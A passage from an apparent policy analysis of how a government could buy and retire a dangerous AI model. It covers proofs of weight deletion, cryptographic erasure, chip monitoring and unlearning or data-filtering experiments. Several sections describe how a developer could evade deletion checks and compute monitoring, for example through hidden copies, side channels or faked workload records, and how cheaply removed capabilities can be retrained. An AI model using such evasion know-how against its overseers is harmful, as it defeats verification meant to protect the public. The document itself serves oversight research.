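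Supporters of these orders argue that a fine can be too small. In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube, and one commissioner objected that Google would keep an algorithm that the data had improved. If a company gains $100 million from a model built on illegal data and pays a $20 million fine, it is still $80 million ahead. Destroying the model takes away the gain and discourages others. Unlike a fine, it also stops any harm that the model would keep doing.

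Wilf-Townsend accepts these advantages but objects that the penalty can be far out of proportion. Under the FTC's wording, a company might have to destroy a $200 million model because of one illegal file in a million, even if the file contributed nothing to the model's value or to any harm. Private opponents could also threaten deletion, turning a small claim into one that could ruin a company. He proposes that courts consider how much the company was to blame, who the deletion would hurt and whether a milder remedy would work. No court had ruled on the remedy when he wrote.

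Hutson, Whitney and Conrad also argue in *Forget Me Not?* that the remedy should fit the harm. They suggest unlearning (further training to remove particular knowledge from a model) for less serious cases and full deletion for worse ones. They warn that unlearning can leave traces that an attacker could recover, so a regulator that accepts it too readily might let a company stop at an incomplete fix.

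The phrase "in whole or in part" is the most useful part of the orders for a purchase scheme, because a contract with similar wording would cover everything a company had derived from Heron. The objection about proportion matters less in a purchase, because the company can name a price for everything it has to destroy. But it matters a great deal if the government plans to back its offer with the threat of an order, since a company that expects to win in court has less reason to sell.

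### Destroying files for security

Governments have also destroyed dangerous files to keep them from spies and weapon makers. Swiss investigators seized a large collection of computer files and papers, including nuclear weapon designs, from the Tinner family. The Tinners were engineers who had supplied the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network, which sold nuclear technology to Libya and others. In November 2007, the Swiss government secretly decided to destroy the collection, with experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency watching, and it announced this in May 2008.

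Police had seized the material, so the government had good control of it and didn't have to trust a seller. But in 2009 the government announced that copies of some of the files had turned up in the federal prosecutors' archives. Officials also didn't know who else in Khan's network had copied the designs before the seizure. The analyst David Albright warned in 2008 that the network might already have passed them on.

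Destroying the files left fewer places from which someone could steal the plans, but it also destroyed evidence in a criminal case against the Tinners. A buyer of AI models would face a similar trade-off, because destroying a model also destroys the best evidence of what it could do and of whether the company described it honestly.

In 2013 the British government pressed *The Guardian* to give up or destroy its copy of secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. On 20 July three members of staff used angle grinders and drills to destroy the drives and various circuit-board chips of the computers in the newspaper's basement, while two technicians from GCHQ, the British electronic spy agency, watched.

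Unlike ransom payers, the two technicians had direct access to the computers and could be sure they would never work again. But the newspaper's editor, Alan Rusbridger, had already told officials that copies existed in other countries, and *The Guardian* carried on reporting from New York, so the destruction did not stop the reporting. Officials also said they wanted to keep foreign spies from stealing the files from a London office, and the destruction may have helped a little with that.

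Likewise, a government that pays to destroy one copy of a stolen model could reduce the risk of theft at one site but would achieve little else.

### Buying software flaws and publishing them

Knowledge of a software flaw can lose its power once the flaw is made public, even if no one recovers the copies. Such a flaw may let an attacker break into every computer that runs the program, and governments and criminals pay to learn about them. In a 2014 speech, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, Dan Geer proposed that the United States openly outbid everyone for these flaws, perhaps by a factor of ten, and publish every one it bought. Geer was then head of information security at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for the CIA.

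When a flaw is published, the program's maker learns about it and writes a fix, which users install. An attack that relies on the flaw then fails on an updated computer, even if the attacker paid a million dollars for the flaw and has a hundred copies of the attack code. Defenders can therefore protect computers by updating them, without having to delete the code.

EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows, leaked in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to infect hundreds of thousands of computers that had not been updated. Updated computers were safe from that flaw, and the NSA could not have bought that protection by paying whoever leaked the code.

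Geer's plan also avoids much of the problem of induced production. A high price for dangerous models encourages companies to create new ones, but a high price for software flaws mostly encourages people to find flaws that already exist, which makes software safer. A programmer could still plant a flaw in order to sell it, but a scheme could partly prevent this by refusing to buy from people who worked on the program.

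Geer acknowledged that the plan makes sense only if flaws are scarce. Buying and fixing 80 flaws leaves attackers with little if a program has 100, but makes hardly any difference if it has a million, because attackers will mostly hold other flaws. How often two parties find the same flaw gives some idea of which case is closer to the truth.

Two studies from 2017 give different estimates of how often separate people find the same software flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 attack programs that RAND had obtained from a private group. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws within a year, and a flaw lasted almost seven years on average before it became public. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other widely used software and estimated that two or more people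 independently discover 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year.

If a government bought and published 1,000 flaws, others would have found about 57 of them within a year at the first rate and 150 to 200 at the second. Much of the gap is probably because the studies examined different sets of flaws. RAND's group wanted flaws that would stay secret, so it had reason to keep the ones that were hard to find. Herr and colleagues used public bug reports, which include easier flaws and cover popular programs that many people search at once. Neither study could count flaws that a foreign spy agency found and kept quiet, which is the overlap that matters most for Geer's plan.

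### Whether model weights have an equivalent

Publishing a software flaw helps people fix it, but publishing Heron's weights would let everyone use the model to break into computers. The flaws Heron finds are worth publishing. Before deleting the model, a government could pay the company to run it on widely used software and send the results to the software's maintainers. Once they fixed the flaws, every copy of Heron would be less dangerous, including any stolen copy nobody knows about.

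If maintainers correct 80 percent of the flaws Heron can use, and 75 percent of computers install each correction, that closes 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent of the openings and leaves 40 percent. Raising installation to 95 percent would leave only 24 percent. Faster updates might therefore do more good than paying Heron's company a higher price, and they would also protect against other models that find the same flaws.

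This has limits even for computer security. Programmers write software with new flaws every day, and a thief could train a stolen copy of Heron further until it found flaws that the original had missed. Attackers can also study a correction to learn what was wrong and attack whoever hasn't installed it yet, so maintainers would need time before the details became public. Geer's question about scarcity also matters here, because if Heron can find new flaws in the same program indefinitely, a single round of repairs would help only briefly.

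Other dangerous capabilities are much harder to neutralise. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the nearest equivalents to a software update are vaccines, better ventilation and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These can take years, and a vaccine protects only against particular pathogens. If a model is very good at deceiving people, warnings may help somewhat, but people can't be updated like software. In these cases the buyer still needs the copies deleted.

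## What can be proved about the deletion of model weights

When a company says it has deleted Heron, it could mean that one machine no longer holds the weights, that none of its machines do, or that nobody does. The buyer wants the last of these, but most methods computer scientists have developed support only the claim about one machine.

| Claim | What can support it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
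| This machine no longer holds the weights | Filling the machine with other data and testing that the data is there | Copies on every other machine |
| None of the company's machines hold them | The same test on all its machines at once, and staff who would report a hidden copy | Machines the buyer doesn't know about |
| Nobody holds them | Records showing that no readable copy ever left a guarded site | Copies made before the records began |

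### Filling a machine with other data

Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, wanted to clean cheap sensors that might carry malicious software. They didn't look for the malware. They made the sensor store so much other data that the malware had nowhere to stay. In the simplest version of their proof of secure erasure:

1. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as it can store.
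2. The device writes them over everything it holds.
3. The device sends them back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

Random data can't be compressed, so a device sent enough of it to fill its memory can keep an old file only by leaving out some of the new data. Suppose a device can store 1,000 bits and is sent 1,000 random bits, but secretly keeps a 20-bit file. It has room for only 980 of the random bits, so to return all 1,000 it must guess the other 20, and its chance of guessing correctly is about one in a million. Any realistic file is much larger than 20 bits, which makes the chance negligible.

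Sending all the random data back is slow, so the device can return a short checksum instead. An ordinary checksum would not prove that the device had stored the data, because the device could calculate it as the bits arrive and then discard them. Perito and Tsudik use a checksum that also needs a key, which the verifier sends last, so the device must store the data before it can calculate the checksum. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about a minute and the fastest checksum took another 28 seconds.

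The verifier can save more time by checking only some blocks of memory. If a share *f* of the blocks is wrong and the verifier checks *t* blocks at random:

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*t*

With 1 percent of the blocks wrong and 512 checks, that comes to about 99.4 percent. (The paper prints 99.94, which doesn't match its own formula.)

The proof depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, since a hidden extra chip could hold the old file. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has modified the hardware, and say that no software test can work if somebody has. The second is that the device gets no outside help. Otherwise it could send the random data to an accomplice, keep its old file, and get the answers from the accomplice. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the sensor's radio to prevent this.

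*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) reports that every software-based protocol up to 2019 assumed the device was isolated from outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces that assumption with a time limit. The verifier asks for random blocks one at a time, and each answer has to arrive sooner than a distant accomplice could supply it. In one version, the verifier sends only a short seed, from which the device calculates the data that fills its memory. The calculation is deliberately slow, so a device that discards part of the data can't recalculate it in time. Bursuc and colleagues prove that this erases all but a small proportion of the memory, whereas a proof for one earlier protocol covered only 1/32 of it.

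Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only a single moment. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines erasure as requiring that the device's entire writable memory match the verifier's data at some step. Someone could copy the weights back from another drive a minute later.

### Hiding a terabyte in an exabyte

AI hardware has much more memory than a sensor. In *Memory Wipes*, a post from the engineering firm Amodo Design, samdorey reports testing Bursuc and colleagues' method on Nvidia H200 chips. The first estimate for 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) of memory was 61 hours, because the machine had to calculate about 2,000 values for every one it kept. Splitting the memory into smaller pieces and processing them in parallel made this far faster. The firm now estimates 43 minutes for the working memory of one tray of newer Nvidia GB200 chips.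 Including the tray's 15 terabytes of disk raises the estimate to about 24 hours, because the test drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after the first 12 gibibytes.

The inspectors would have to unplug the cables between the machines or fill all the connected machines at once. Otherwise, the company could move Heron from one machine to the next ahead of the test. Timing a machine's responses is little help inside a data centre, because the missing data may be on the next machine in the rack. According to Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a machine takes about 0.1 microseconds to read its own memory and one or two microseconds to fetch data from a neighbour. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell the two apart.

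Suppose a site has one exabyte of storage, which is a million terabytes, and the model Heron takes up one terabyte. If the company overwrites 99.9999 percent of the storage, the remaining 0.0001 percent is exactly enough to hold the whole model.

Checking the random data is much easier than filling the site with it. By the formula above, if a millionth of the data were missing, three million random checks would detect this with 95 percent probability. At a thousandth of a second each, the checks would take 50 minutes. Sending an exabyte of random data through one 400-gigabit link would take about 230 days, so the machines would have to generate the data themselves, in parallel. At the speed Amodo estimates for a GB200 tray, that might take a day or so, during which the site could do nothing else.

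Most of that exabyte holds files that customers want to keep, so the company would have to move them elsewhere and return them after the test. Encrypted weights and encrypted customer backups both look like random noise, so inspectors couldn't tell whether one of the backups was Heron. They could insist on reading everything, which customers would be unlikely to accept, or exempt some files and lose the proof of deletion.

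The test also can't overwrite the software that runs it, so some storage stays unwiped. Amodo hopes to get this remainder below one gibibyte. If that holds for each machine, a thousand machines could still have up to about a terabyte unwiped in total. A site with an exabyte of storage could have many thousands of machines, and so even more unwiped space, though most of it would hold system software, which would make hiding a model there difficult. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo hasn't worked out how to wipe it.

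A buyer might do better to skip the protocol and watch the company shred every drive that ever held Heron. Shredding uses up more hardware but leaves less room for dispute. Both methods cover only the drives the buyer knows about.

### Why an earlier copy can't be ruled out

No protocol can prove that every copy of ordinary data has been deleted. Suppose two companies have identical machines, but one has copied Heron to a portable drive and hidden it elsewhere. Both let inspectors wipe every machine they own. Copying a file doesn't change the original, so any test on the machines gives the same result for both companies. An access log might show the copying, but the company runs the log and could alter it.

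Quantum physics makes it possible to prove deletion, but only for data in quantum form. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it in one way destroys what another measurement would have revealed. In 2020 the cryptographers Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used these two facts to design encryption with certified deletion. The sender encodes a message in particles prepared in two different ways, without telling the recipient which is which. To delete the message, the recipient measures all the particles in the second way and reports the results. This destroys the information in the first group, which carried the message, and the sender can check the report against the second group. A recipient who passes the check can't read the message even after getting the decryption key.

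The guarantee applies only to a recipient who hasn't yet decrypted the message, because a recipient who has read it could have made an ordinary copy. AI chips calculate with ordinary numbers, so Heron's weights have been in copyable form since training began. Storing them in quantum form now would not rule out copies made earlier.

Proving that one has a file is much easier than proving that one has deleted it. The verifier keeps a fingerprint of the file, a short number calculated from its contents, and asks for randomly chosen pieces. Only someone who has the file can keep producing pieces that fit the fingerprint. This test could show that a developer has kept an old model as promised, but it cannot show that a developer has deleted one, because a company that still has the file can fail the test on purpose.

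The proof of secure erasure gets around this by testing whether the device holds something else. If random data demonstrably fills the device's memory, the device can't also hold Heron. The method requires knowing how much memory there is to fill, so it can't rule out copies outside the company's data centre.

### Destroying a key instead of a file

Encryption can deal with copies that nobody can find, if someone set it up early enough. Suppose every stored copy of Heron is encrypted with the same key. The weights fill a terabyte, but the key is only 32 bytes long. Destroying every copy of the key makes all the encrypted copies useless, including those on forgotten backups and stolen drives. The US standards institute NIST accepts this method, called cryptographic erasure, in its guidance as a way of clearing encrypted storage.

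When the deal starts, the buyer and the company can each contribute a random number, and protected hardware combines the two to make the key. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key. To retire Heron, the buyer destroys its own number and doesn't have to trust the company to do the same.

However, the complete key has to exist somewhere whenever the model runs. If the company has read it even once, it can write it down on a sheet of paper. The scheme therefore works only if the following has been true since the first day of training:

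- The hardware made the key internally and never let anyone see it.
- It encrypted every checkpoint, backup and transfer before the data left the protected chips.
- Both sides approved the code that ran there, since the company could otherwise have written a program that prints out the weights.

Encryption comes too late for a model that already exists in readable form. Encrypting Heron today would not affect an unencrypted copy made last year.

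Some of the hardware needed to prove deletion already exists. Chips with "confidential computing" keep data encrypted outside a protected area and can produce a signed statement of which software they are running. Verda, a cloud company that sells this service, claims on its *confidential computing* page that the keys for memory and for the state of the graphics chip stay inside secure parts of the AMD and Nvidia hardware. But the service is meant to protect a customer's data from the cloud company, whereas a purchase scheme has to guard against the customer, who owns the model and normally decides what code runs.

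Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count such features among the most promising ways to check what AI chips are doing, but warn of unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers. They list as an open problem how to verify where models and data are when the operator is trying to disguise their location, which cryptographic erasure requires.

Rival states would have even less reason to rely on a chip. Cankaya points out that researchers have built a hardware trojan by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to spot even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A government that buys from a company in its own country, and already trusts the chipmaker,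 has more reason to rely on a chip than rival states do.

### Barnett's objection

Barnett, who is considering rival states, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A state that has honestly deleted everything may have no way to prove it. He notes that ordinary training leaves copies behind, and that even if a developer keeps tamper-proof logs throughout training, someone could still extract the weights through a side channel, an unintended signal such as the power a chip draws while it calculates. This would be far easier for the developer than for a spy, because the developer owns the chips. Surveillance that starts after training also can't show whether copies were taken out of the building earlier.

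He concludes that governments should stop such models from being trained. If one is trained anyway, he thinks they should at least keep monitoring the developer and what its chips are running, though even that may not be enough.

The side-channel part of this argument is weaker than it looks when the site is well guarded. Cankaya, who works at the same institute as Barnett, thinks that keeping hidden signals below a few thousand bits per second is much more achievable than stopping them altogether. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a terabyte would take about 250 years, but a 32-byte key would take a quarter of a second. So cryptographic erasure is risky if encrypted copies of the model are already outside the site, because the company then only has to get the key out.

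Barnett's point about earlier copies is harder to answer, and the only real answer is to start recording before training does. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work roughly like this:

1. A glass splitter copies the light passing through the cable, and a simple device calculates fingerprints of all the data.
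2. The inspectors receive the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the contents. The company keeps the data itself.
3. Months later, the inspectors can pick any fingerprint and demand the matching data. The company has to feed it into a sealed facility, which checks whether the data was what the company said and reports only the result.

A company that sent Heron out through the cable would have to produce the data, and the facility would recognise it. If the company made up other data instead, the fingerprint wouldn't match. Guards would also have to search everyone who leaves, since a terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

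If such a record covered a site from before the first day of training, and the developer then filled or shredded every drive inside, the buyer would have good evidence that no copy was left anywhere. No published work reports anyone doing this. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The larger obstacle is that the developer would have to train its model inside a sealed perimeter, possibly as large as the whole cluster. Researchers couldn't take checkpoints home, and the perimeter would have to include any other data centre that received a copy. The developer would have to accept these restrictions years before anyone offered to buy the model.

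The larger reports on verification sound more hopeful than Barnett, but they deal with a different task. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance with rules on AI. One uses features built into the chips, one uses external sensors that measure things like power, and one uses external taps on the cables between chips. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually work alone, although companies could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

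All of this is aimed at uses of thousands of chips over several months. A training run on that scale is hard to hide and needs many people who might talk, whereas one person can copy Heron in 20 seconds on a 400-gigabit link. Whistleblowers are still probably the best source of evidence available today about a company's hidden copies, because the company would need staff to run and use the model. They are less likely to expose an unused copy on a drive in a safe, since keeping it there takes hardly anybody.

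### Balancing the books

A buyer usually starts with the seller's baseline declaration. With nuclear material, inspectors can test such a list because matter doesn't multiply. They calculate:

missing material = opening stock + production − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, makes 500 and ships 480, it should have 120 left. If inspectors weigh only 118, the plant has to explain the other 2.

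The method isn't exact even for an honest owner. When the US Department of Energy added up 50 years of plutonium records in 1996, it could not account for 2.8 of the roughly 111 tonnes the country had made or acquired. Measurement errors and material stuck in pipes can explain such gaps, but international inspectors count 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so 2.8 tonnes is enough for about 350.

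Inspectors can also work out what a plant produced in the past. After South Africa declared its stock of enriched uranium in 1991, inspectors used the plant's operating records to estimate how much it could have made, and found the declaration consistent with that estimate. Some reactors also contain a physical record, because their graphite changes measurably as they produce plutonium.

Copying a file leaves no shortage like the missing 2 kilograms. If a company with ten copies of Heron makes an eleventh and doesn't record it, the first ten are still there and its books still balance.

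Inspectors can compare the computing a company has declared with the amount its chips could have done. A site with 20,000 chips has 1.8 million chip-days available in 90 days. If the company's records account for 1.7 million, the other 100,000 were either idle or used for something undeclared. That is enough to run 10,000 chips for ten days, which could be a serious amount of further training. Computing records can therefore help show whether the company has declared every model it trained, but not how many copies it made, because copying uses almost no computing.

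The inspectors would also have to check that the records are true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that data centres keep a register of what their chips do. Inspectors would pick entries and repeat part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the result matches, the chips probably did what the register says. The drawback is that the trusted data centre needs the company's code, even if it reports only whether the result matched.

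Sensors can provide a rough check on the totals. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws. Its references include a set of recordings in which training runs are hidden inside work the operator declared as serving customers, the kind of cheating a buyer would worry about. A company could also invent code and data that pass a partial rerun but aren't what it actually ran. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

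A log that only the company holds proves much less. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which tests whether a training run can be replayed exactly from detailed records, protects those records with fingerprints. It acknowledges that a dishonest operator who controls both a file and its recorded fingerprint could change the two together. To prevent this, the operator has to give each fingerprint to someone else when it is made. Cankaya suggests requiring developers to send an independent body a fingerprint of every checkpoint, both during and after training.

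Good records also make retirement harder. If a log is complete enough to replay Heron's training, anyone with the log and enough chips can make Heron again. The buyer needs the log to check the declaration and then needs the company to destroy it, but the company could keep a hidden copy, just as it could with the weights. A cheat who kept only the log would still have to pay for the computing to retrain Heron.

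A baseline declaration is worth having despite these gaps. It should list every model, checkpoint and derived version with its fingerprint and location. The buyer can check that the listed copies exist. If an unlisted copy turns up later, the company can't claim that it misunderstood what the deal covered, and an employee who finds the copy knows that something is wrong. The fingerprint alone won't identify a disguised copy, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely. Inspectors would have to compare the two models' weights or behaviour.

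### Watching the chips instead

Weights can't do anything until someone runs them, so if the buyer can't prove that Heron is gone, it could try to make sure that nobody runs the model. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Inspectors can look for forbidden uses of chips, such as work on biological weapons, or check that the chips run only approved models.

Checking for approved models is the clearer task. The company declares what its chips have done, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the calculations. Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 checks find nothing wrong, the inspectors can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the declared work is false. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the site.

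For Heron, 0.1 percent may still be too much, because on a site with 100,000 chips it equals 100 chips, and a model like Kimi K3 needs only eight. To be 95 percent confident of catching eight chips' worth of false reports, the inspectors would need about 37,000 checks. That many checks seems manageable if they can repeat the work directly. A company that doesn't want to show them its model could instead supply zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a calculation was correct without revealing what went into it. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 37,000 proofs would take one chip almost a year, and K3 is about 200 times larger than the model in that test.

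The sample covers only chips the inspectors know about. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would gather chips into monitored data centres, and he points to proposals, including one by Harack and others in 2025, for chips that report their location. Those rules are designed to stop large training runs, so they can exempt small clusters. But if a dangerous model already exists, the inspectors have to watch every cluster that could run it. Eight chips fit in one cabinet, and smugglers already move far more than that. Barnett therefore thinks containing such a model may be prohibitively difficult.

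Monitoring is more practical if the buyer is worried about one company and not the whole world. Heron's company earns money from large sites that it can't easily hide, and inspectors could watch those. A hidden copy running on a secret cluster of eight chips could still break into computers, but it couldn't serve thousands of paying customers. Monitoring would therefore remove most of a hidden copy's commercial value, but much less of its value to a spy agency, which may need to run the model only a few times.

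The company would also have to accept inspectors for as long as Heron remains dangerous. Cankaya hopes to keep the monitoring equipment below 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 percent. For a site with $5 billion of chips, those limits are still $500 million and $50 million. If the two sides can't agree on a way to monitor the chips, Barnett's last resort is to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power, which would stop Heron and everything else the company sells.

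## Experiments on removing dangerous capabilities from models

Converting Heron would remove only its ability to break into systems, while switching off the chips would stop everything its company sells. Russia's diluted uranium is the standard for a good conversion because it still fuelled power stations, and restoring it would have taken about 32 percent of the original enrichment work.

Computer scientists have tried four ways of removing capabilities from AI models. They can train a finished model to forget a capability, leave the dangerous texts out of training, train a new model on the answers of one that has learned to forget, or confine the capability to weights that they later cut out. Most of the experiments remove a harmless stand-in, such as medicine or the Korean language. Researchers usually measure the amount of training in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

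### Training a finished model to forget

Unlearning starts from a model that already exists, so it is the closest match to diluting uranium. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test and an unlearning method that researchers still use for comparison. The test, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves, but someone who can answer them probably knows things that would help them make a weapon or attack a computer.

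The method is called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning:

1. The developer collects some texts that the model should forget and others that it should still handle well.
2. When the model reads a text it should forget, training pushes the numbers it calculates along the way towards a random direction, which scrambles its handling of the subject.
3. When it reads a text it should keep, training holds those numbers close to what they were before.

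*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU can lower a model's score on the WMDP biology questions without greatly lowering its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. RMU can do more damage when the knowledge to be removed is close to the knowledge to be kept. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tried to make a small model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After RMU, the model solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems, but only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems. A method that trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over all possible answers did better, with 1.3 and 80 percent respectively.

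The main weakness of unlearning is that it mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it, so a little further training can bring the knowledge back.

### Leaving the dangerous texts out

A developer can avoid this weakness by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. Each model read 550 billion tokens. The filter had two stages:

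1. An AI model read 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology and listed their key terms. A program then set aside every training document that contained two or more of those terms, which was about 8 percent of them.
2. A much smaller model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the documents set aside and put back the ones it judged harmless.

For most of the training data, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed everything the first had flagged. Even with both stages, filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training. They found no loss of ability outside biology. On the harder form of the WMDP biology test, in which a model can't compare the answer choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models also largely withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of threat-related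 biology, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, because a long news report may contain only one sentence about a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

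Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The paper adds that nobody had yet tested how well this protection holds up in such models. A government that paid for this filtering would have faced the additionality problem again, since the developers did it anyway.

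*DETER* (2026) explores a variation in which the developer uses the dangerous texts during training to make the model harder to teach later.

### Training a fresh model on the old one's answers

Filtering is no help with a model that has already read everything. Lee and colleagues found a way to use such a model without passing on all it knows:

1. Apply an unlearning method to the old model, so that it stops showing the unwanted knowledge.
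2. Create a new model with random weights.
3. Train the new model to copy the old one's predictions on ordinary text.

This is distillation, the technique that Moonshot allegedly used on Fable. The old model still has the unwanted knowledge in its weights, but the new model is trained only on the old model's predictions. Those predictions don't reveal the knowledge, so the new model doesn't learn it.

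Training a completely new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging a copy of the old one and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × old weights + *α* × *β* × random noise

The number *α* sets how much of the old model to destroy, from zero, which leaves the weights unchanged, to one, which leaves nothing of them. *β* sets the strength of the noise and matters less. After the damage, the copy learns from the old model's predictions until it regains at least 95 percent of the abilities it should keep or has gone through the training data once. More damage makes the unwanted knowledge harder to restore, but the repair takes more compute.

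The main experiment aimed to remove Korean from a model with 100 million weights, trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning Korean as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took only 60 to 80 percent as much computing. The developer had to label just 0.01 percent of the training data.

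The results were less impressive on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 with about two billion weights. Restoring its knowledge of the WMDP subjects became harder, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88 percent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they didn't repair the model for long enough, because they used only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma's original training did.

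### Confining the capability to weights that can be cut out

Knowledge normally spreads throughout a model's weights, which makes it hard to remove after training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to control where the model stores it. During training, each text produces small corrections to the weights, and the developer uses a mask to choose which weights that text can change.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, which they trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia:

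1. They reserved a few percent of each layer of the model for biology.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, they let it change only the reserved weights.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to work without them.
4. For the remaining articles, they trained the model normally.
5. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

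This method depends less on perfect labels than filtering does. An article about medicine may contain a lot of biology, and if a filter misses it, the model learns it. Here, once the reserved weights have started to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology mostly changes those weights too. In a separate test on children's stories in English and Spanish, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved weights were cut, it retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens.

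The removal also made the Wikipedia model slightly weaker on general subjects, where it did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 percent less computing.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. They put virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language in separate removable modules. Since the developer can keep or remove each of the four modules, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. With 800 million weights, these versions were nearly as good at general subjects as an ordinary model, and removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data.

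Roland and colleagues measure how much of a removed subject remains as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text about that subject equally well. When they withheld half of the labels, the removed subjects were at 60 percent, compared with 85 percent for filtering. This is much better than filtering but still far from zero. At least some of the remainder is general skill with language, which helps in predicting any text.

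### What it costs to bring the capability back

The Wikipedia experiment gives the clearest figures for restoration cost. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with RMU and with two filters, one that removed only biology and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then trained each model further, on half biology and half other text, until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it. For models of the same size, cost rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so:

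restoration cost = 2 × biology tokens needed ÷ 3.7 billion

| Method | Biology tokens needed | Restoration cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | 0.7% |
| Filter, biology only | 85 million | 4.6% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 5.0% |
| Reserved weights, cut out | 92 million | 5.0% |

If the same percentages applied to Heron, which cost $200 million to train, its company could undo the unlearning for $1.4 million and any of the other methods for about $10 million.

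A model trained on almost no biology can catch up for 5 percent of the original training cost because biology made up only 3.7 percent of the training text, or about 137 million tokens. Relearning it took 92 million tokens, two thirds of the original amount, so the removal was thorough. But the model still had its grammar, its general knowledge and everything else it had learned from the other 96 percent of the text. Diluted uranium also keeps most of the enrichment work, but a converted model keeps even more of the work that went into training it.

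A narrower capability would be cheaper to restore. If the dangerous texts were 0.1 percent of the training data and the proportions stayed the same, restoration would cost about 0.13 percent, or roughly $270,000 for Heron. This is a rough extrapolation from one small model, but it suggests that restoration would cost far less than the 80 percent that would make conversion almost as good as retirement.

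Rathi and Radford also measured how much retraining on medical text their models needed to match an unfiltered one, as a share of the original training. At the largest size, the model with the best token filter needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU. Their figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model had learned, not how hard it would be to teach.

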